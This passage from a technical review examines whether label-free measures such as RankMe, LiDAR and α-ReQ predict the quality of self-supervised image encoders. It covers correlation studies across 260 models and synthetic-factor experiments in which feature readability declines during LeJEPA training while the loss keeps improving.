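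RankMe may predict accuracy largely because it reflects the number of units. Its maximum is the number of units, so models with more units can score higher. Within a family of models, the larger ones usually have both more units and higher accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of units, only one of the 24 correlations with accuracy was still positive and significant, and eight were significantly negative.

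Dividing by the number of units can overcorrect, though. Suppose a model with 400 units has a RankMe of 300 and a model with 2,000 units has a RankMe of 1,000. The wide model has the higher RankMe, but after dividing, the narrow model scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.5. If RankMe tends to grow more slowly than width, the divided score will be biased against wide models.

Comparing models of similar width avoids both problems. Arputharaj and colleagues also sorted the models into four bands by number of units, which again gives 24 comparisons on the main datasets. RankMe's correlation was significantly positive in three and significantly negative in two. The three positive results were all in the widest band, where the number of units still varies a lot. Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly in the expected direction in 16 comparisons and in the wrong direction in one. These results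 suggest that intrinsic dimension measures something other than size and that RankMe on encoder outputs mostly does not. They are better evidence for this than the comparisons within architectures.

### What the choice of probe changes

The condition number's correlations in the table are all positive, although in theory a high value is bad. They mostly disappear with the nearest-neighbour probe, where four of the six lie between −0.03 and 0.04. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that the correlations come from the regression probe, whose solution depends directly on the condition number, not from the quality of the features.

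That explains why the probe matters but not why the sign is wrong, since a high condition number should make a regression less stable. A likelier explanation is that linear probes can amplify weak directions and nearest-neighbour classifiers cannot. If a representation has two directions with singular values 4 and 1, and the label depends only on the weak one, a linear probe can ignore the strong direction and put a large weight on the weak one. In nearest-neighbour classification, the strong direction accounts for 16/17 of the squared distance on average, which obscures the differences related to the label. A high condition number can mean that a model has many weak directions as well as strong ones, which would help a linear probe but not a nearest-neighbour classifier.

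Arputharaj and colleagues also trained linear probes gradually for about 120 of the models. The correlations that appear to be for the condition number are 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on CIFAR-100, both significant. If so, the correlation depends on using a linear probe, but not on solving the regression in one step.

The choice of probe also affects how well other measures predict accuracy. On a texture dataset outside the main six, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was −0.40 with the regression probe and 0.53 with nearest neighbours. The dataset has only a few thousand training images, not many more than the number of units in the widest models. With so few images, a regression with such a small penalty can fit the training labels almost exactly but predict new ones badly, which would lower the measured accuracy of wide models with a high RankMe.

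Self-Cluster's correlations with accuracy are roughly three times as large when accuracy is measured with the nearest-neighbour probe instead of the regression probe. Among Vision Transformers, they go from insignificant on all six datasets to between −0.84 and −0.94. Arputharaj and colleagues distrust this result because the probe and the measure both rely on cosines between images, and they use the regression probe for their main conclusions.

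### Results for the self-supervised models

Most of the 260 models learned from labels, so the pooled results mainly describe supervised networks. The next table covers only the 32 models that Arputharaj and colleagues classify as self-supervised. It uses the regression probe, and italics again mark correlations that are not significant.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
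|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | *0.23* | *0.33* | *0.15* | *−0.18* | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| RankMe divided by width | 0.61 | 0.50 | *0.28* | *0.02* | 0.56 | *0.00* |
| NE-Sum | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.91 | −0.89 | −0.63 | *−0.25* |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.69 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.88 | −0.52 | *0.28* |

Self-Cluster had the strongest correlation with accuracy on five of the six datasets, and NE-Sum was the only measure with a significant correlation on all six. Among supervised models, Self-Cluster did not predict accuracy on any of the datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that how evenly a self-supervised model spreads its features is informative because many self-supervised methods are designed to spread them evenly to prevent collapse, whereas supervised training is not.

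Self-Cluster was close to 0 for Vision Transformers trained with self-supervision and close to 1 for many of those trained with labels. A score near 1 normally suggests collapse, but a large component shared by every image could also produce a high score without harming a linear probe. Subtracting the mean before computing the score would show whether a shared component is the cause.

The spectrum's slope also predicted accuracy better within this group, with correlations of −0.62 on CIFAR-100, −0.70 on ImageNet and −0.71 on Places-365. Models with flatter spectra were more accurate, which fits the theory behind α only if most of the slopes were above 1, where a flatter spectrum is closer to the ideal.

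Satellite images are an exception to most of these patterns. Plain RankMe did best on EuroSAT, and with the nearest-neighbour probe, higher intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with higher accuracy (0.52). Classifying land use may depend on properties that an encoder trained on everyday photographs can discard without losing accuracy on other tasks.

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 32 models. On ImageNet, the usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.86 to −0.51 for Self-Cluster and −0.70 to −0.13 for intrinsic dimension, so it is unclear which correlates more strongly with accuracy. These intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent and many come from the same few families, such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and VICReg. At least three of the 32 also appear to have been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, judging by their names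 and listed training data.

RankMe's weak results here suggest that it is a poor way to choose between published encoders. They are not a fair test of Garrido and colleagues' proposal, because Arputharaj and colleagues computed RankMe on encoder outputs and compared many methods at once.

All the datasets are for classification, and each model is represented by one vector per image. Given Ericsson and colleagues' results, a measure that predicts classification accuracy may not predict performance on tasks such as segmentation. For a Vision Transformer, Arputharaj and colleagues used the class token as the vector. A measure computed on that token would have missed the decline in DINOv3's patch features.

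## Testing label-free measures on networks whose content is known

Most of the evidence for label-free measures comes from comparing them with accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues made this comparison across 260 models, and the RankMe, LiDAR and α-ReQ papers made it for their own measures. But encoders with the same accuracy can differ in content, as encoder A (shape and texture) and encoder B (shape and noise) do. A measure that agreed perfectly with accuracy on shape would give A and B the same score, so even a very high correlation with accuracy can't show that a measure reflects what a network has learned.

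Some of the evidence does not involve accuracy. For example, Thilak and colleagues prove that extra coordinates of noise hardly raise LiDAR. Label-free measures may still track content, but correlations with accuracy can't settle whether they do.

One reply is that the measures were never meant to describe what a network has learned. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe for choosing training settings, and Arputharaj and colleagues describe label-free measures as an efficient way to choose between published models. I think this reply succeeds for someone who wants an accurate bird classifier, because they need only a measure that predicts accuracy on birds.

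It does not cover developers whose intended task is unlike any that researchers have tested, and these developers need a label-free measure most. Nor does it cover people who watch a measure during training to check that a network is still learning, which treats the measure as evidence about content.

### Images with known factors

A researcher can test label-free measures on computer-generated images. A program draws each image from a few numbers, called factors, such as an object's size and position. The researcher knows every factor's value and can train a probe for each one. The probes still need labels, but together they cover everything in the images except random noise, whereas nobody could list every property of a photograph.

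Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors to study whether each factor had its own coordinate. They proved that images alone can't determine this without further assumptions. For example, if two independent factors each follow the same bell curve, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new independent factors with the same bell curves, so the same images could have come from either pair.

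Locatello and colleagues also looked for a label-free score, such as reconstruction error, that would reliably pick out the well-organised models, and found none. The training method and its main setting together explained 59% of the variation in how well organised the models were. The rest came from the random seed, so a developer would have to tell good runs from bad ones even when their settings were identical.

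### Encoders that lost what they had learned

In October 2026, Kakati used images with known factors to track encoders during training. The images imitate readings from a four-layer particle detector. Each image has three factors: an energy, which mainly sets the overall intensity, and two shape coordinates, which set how the intensity spreads over the layers. The program draws 100 random points per layer from the resulting pattern, which makes the image grainy. The two views of an image share only these three factors, because each view has its own random points, so the training objective never requires the encoder to discard the factors.

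Kakati trained small Vision Transformers, with 0.7 million weights, using LeJEPA, whose loss adds a Gaussian term to the disagreement between views. At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a lightly penalised linear regression that predicts the factors from the representation. The score for each factor, on images not used for fitting, was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

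where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the factor's true value for image *i*, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Readability is the mean score over the three factors.

A run counts as declining if its readability ends at least 0.07 below its peak. The onset is the first checkpoint after the peak where readability has fallen by at least a fifth of its total drop. If readability peaks at 0.97 and ends at 0.77, the onset is the first checkpoint after the peak at 0.93 or below. Kakati chose this rule after looking at most of the runs, but the main declines were far larger than the 0.07 cut-off.

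In nine of the ten runs with default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly, ending 0.14 to 0.28 below its peak. Some runs partly recovered, but none returned to their peak. During the decline, the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In a larger set of 28 declining runs, the median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end. An untrained encoder scores 0.56 on the default images, so the decline undid roughly half of the gain from training.

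All three factors became harder to read, but the damage was confined to one combination of them. Kakati found almost exactly the same combination in 55 of 56 declines across all experiments. In the 13 runs examined most closely, two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable. This helps explain why RankMe could rise, since the features can spread more evenly while one combination becomes harder to read.

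Changing two details of the calculation did not make effective rank a reliable sign of the decline. When Kakati subtracted the mean first, effective rank still rose in 11 of the 13 runs. On the projector's output, where Garrido and colleagues measured it, RankMe had a median above 15.9 out of a possible 16 both before and after the decline.

Effective rank can also rise as a language model gets worse. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained a small model repeatedly on the same eight examples until its loss on new text was 75% higher than a healthy model's. Its RankMe was also higher than the healthy model's.

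### Lost or only harder to read

Kakati tried two more flexible probes to check whether the information was still there in a form the linear probe could not read. Both showed the decline, and at the end of training each did no better than the linear probe in 12 of 13 runs. The missing combination is therefore less likely to have been hidden in some simple nonlinear form, though another probe might still recover it.

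*Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) compared I-JEPA, SimCLR and a related method, BYOL, on images with several overlapping patterns. Shape was easier to read from an untrained encoder than from any of the trained ones, and Kakati could not tell whether training had removed the information or only made it harder to read. The safe conclusion from the declining runs is therefore that readability fell. That is a real loss for someone who plans to use the features with a linear probe, even if the information survives in them.

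### What the label-free signals indicated

Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels: the loss, its Gaussian term, the standard deviation of the features, LiDAR, and the seven measures that Arputharaj and colleagues had compared. Kakati mainly compared 25 declining runs with 10 runs from the same groups of settings that did not decline. Eight signals had better values in the declining runs at every checkpoint after the onset. The loss and the condition number gave mixed results. Only α-ReQ was worse in the declining runs, where α was further from its supposed ideal of 1.

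The two groups were not perfectly matched, since 19 of the 25 declining runs used the default distribution of shapes, compared with 4 of the 10 others. A run without a decline has no onset, so Kakati had to choose an epoch at which to line it up with the rest. Choosing a different epoch did not change the result for six of the eight signals from 40 epochs after the onset, but it did for the Gaussian term.

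A signal that moves in the wrong direction could still give a warning if its path changes suddenly. Kakati tested three standard ways of detecting such changes. One of them, CUSUM, keeps a running total of unusual changes:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + v_t - 0.5)$$

Here *v*<sub>t</sub> is the latest change in the signal, relative to its normal variation. Small changes leave the total at zero, but three changes of 1.5 in a row raise it to 3. A second total does the same for changes in the opposite direction. The alarm goes off when either total passes a threshold, which Kakati set just above the highest value in a separate group of runs that did not decline.

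The best combinations of signal and method raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. Kakati picked these combinations after seeing the results, which inflates even this figure. The signals that reached 9 were intrinsic dimension, one version of α-ReQ and the Gaussian term. The first two also raised false alarms in five to seven of the 13 runs without a decline, and the Gaussian term did so in two. At best, RankMe detected 6 declines in time, the loss 4 and LiDAR 3. A better detector may exist, since Kakati tried only three methods and set the thresholds on runs with a different distribution of shapes.

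The signals were also poor guides to which checkpoint to keep. In all 28 declining runs, the checkpoints with the lowest loss and the highest RankMe came at or after the onset. Their readability was below the best checkpoint's by a median of 0.21, the same as for the last checkpoint. Choosing by LiDAR did no better.

Choosing checkpoints by α-ReQ lost little in the declining runs and a median of 0.029 in the others, so it was the safest choice here. But it tended to select early checkpoints, and stopping early might have worked as well.

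### The LiDAR variant that detected the decline

LiDAR discounts whatever varies within a group of views. The views are made in the same way as the training views, so here the images in a group should have shared both energy and shape. Kakati first mistakenly made groups whose images shared energy but each had a new shape.

With these groups, CUSUM detected nearly all the declines. When Kakati compared each run's changes with those in the control runs, two of the three detection methods flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines near their onset, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. With the correct groups, they flagged at most one decline.

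The mistaken version worked because LiDAR now discounted shape. The groups therefore differed mainly in energy, and the largest eigenvalue followed energy. As energy became harder to read, that eigenvalue shrank and the eigenvalues became more even, which raised LiDAR. For example, if the largest of three eigenvalues falls from 18 to 8 while the other two stay at 1, LiDAR rises from 1.48 to 1.89.

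This variant can't serve as a monitor on real data, because building the groups requires knowing which factor is energy and redrawing the shape while keeping the energy fixed. Nobody can do that with an ordinary collection of photographs. The score also moves the wrong way, so a developer who read high LiDAR as good would have kept a checkpoint at or after the onset in all 28 declining runs. The variant does show that the features contained a detectable trace of the decline, but finding it required knowing the factors.

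The result for ordinary LiDAR has its own weakness, because Kakati used 64 groups for features with 96 dimensions, while LiDAR's developers recommend using more groups than dimensions.

### What prevented the decline

Ten masked autoencoders, trained on the same kind of images for the same number of epochs, all reached their peak readability at the end of training. So neither the images nor the length of training is enough to cause the decline. Kakati also tried SimCLR's loss, but those encoders never learned anything from the images, so whether contrastive training has the same problem is still unknown.

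The decline also disappeared when the two views had similar shapes instead of identical ones. Kakati made each shape coordinate of the second view from that of the first:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where η is random noise and ρ is the correlation between the views. No run with partly refreshed shapes declined. That includes six runs with ρ = 0.9 that continued for 1,000 epochs and never ended more than 0.012 below their peak.

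Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, offer a possible reason why this matters. They proved that if the factors are Gaussian and every factor is correlated but not identical between views, the best LeJEPA solution reproduces the factors up to a rotation. A feature's correlation between views is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> is the share of the feature's variance that is linear in the factors, *w*<sub>2</sub> the quadratic share, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 and a quadratic one only 0.81, so training for agreement favours the linear feature. With ρ = 1, every feature has a correlation of 1 and this preference vanishes.

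The theorem is consistent with the result but doesn't explain it. It describes the best possible solution rather than the path training takes, and it assumes that the factors determine each image exactly, with no graininess. Energy also stayed identical between the views in the refreshed runs, yet it was part of the combination the default runs lost. Kakati suggests that easily learned features may have suppressed a weaker one. In line with this, the lost combination was among those on which the two views agreed least before the decline, but suppression would have to remove something the encoder had already learned.

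The decline also depends on the training recipe. Kakati used two views per image where LeJEPA's developers suggest ten, and gave the Gaussian term a weight of 0.02 where they suggest 0.05. With the recommended weight, only three of ten runs declined, although the loss still fell and RankMe still rose in those three. One of two runs with a larger encoder declined, and none of the runs with less grainy images did. These results come from one image generator and small encoders, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same decline occurs in full-scale training on photographs.

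### Finished models and single runs

Balestriero and LeCun claim that LeJEPA's loss indicates how good its features are. Across runs with different learning rates, lengths and other settings, they found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between lower loss and higher linear-probe accuracy. Because the weight λ on the Gaussian term affects the size of the loss, they also divided the loss by λ<sup>0.4</sup>, which raised the correlation to nearly 0.99. Based on these results, they recommend using the loss to choose models without labels.

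Kakati's result looks like a contradiction, but a measure can rank finished models perfectly and still mislead someone who follows a single run. Suppose three runs go as follows:

| Run | Loss, epoch 100 | Accuracy, epoch 100 | Loss, epoch 300 | Accuracy, epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 65% | 0.30 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 75% | 0.20 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 85% | 0.10 | 80% |

At epoch 300, runs with lower loss are always more accurate, so the rank correlation is perfect. Yet in every run, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss loses five points of accuracy. Large differences between settings can produce a strong correlation even when accuracy falls as the loss improves within each run.

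A test with known factors also supports using the loss to compare finished models. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on pictures of a model rabbit seen from random directions, using a method like LeJEPA that spreads the representations evenly over a sphere. They tried six weights for the spreading term, with three runs each. A linear probe recovered the viewing direction almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99) when both parts of the loss were close to their ideal values. An encoder could do well on either part alone and still recover the direction less well.

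This result supports Balestriero and LeCun, but the conditions were favourable. The viewing directions in each pair were similar but not identical, as in Kakati's refreshed runs. Nicollier and colleagues also knew the ideal value for the disagreement between views, which someone training on photographs would not, because they had set the correlation between the directions themselves.

The closest evidence for single runs on photographs is in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025), where Dai, Xu and colleagues tested 16 self-supervised methods. They found that segmentation typically got worse late in training while the loss converged and classification kept improving. Within runs, Kendall's tau between segmentation scores and the usual label-free measures averaged −0.08 for RankMe, −0.02 for α-ReQ and −0.30 for LiDAR. Computing the measures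 on patch features raised these averages to 0.24, 0.14 and 0.33, respectively.

Dai and colleagues then designed a measure for this purpose. It adds the effective rank of the patch features to a score for how well separated their clusters are, and its average tau was 0.57. Choosing checkpoints with it improved segmentation by an average of 3.0 points over keeping the last one, or about 2.0 points if one method, MoCo v3, is excluded. Choosing with labels improved segmentation by 3.6 points, and choosing by the loss made it 1.0 point worse.

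Label-free monitoring of a single run therefore seems possible, at least when the developer knows what kind of task the features will be used for. But Dai and colleagues validated their measure mainly against segmentation accuracy, so the circularity argument also applies to it. A network could lose content that segmentation does not need, and their results would not show whether the measure would detect that loss.
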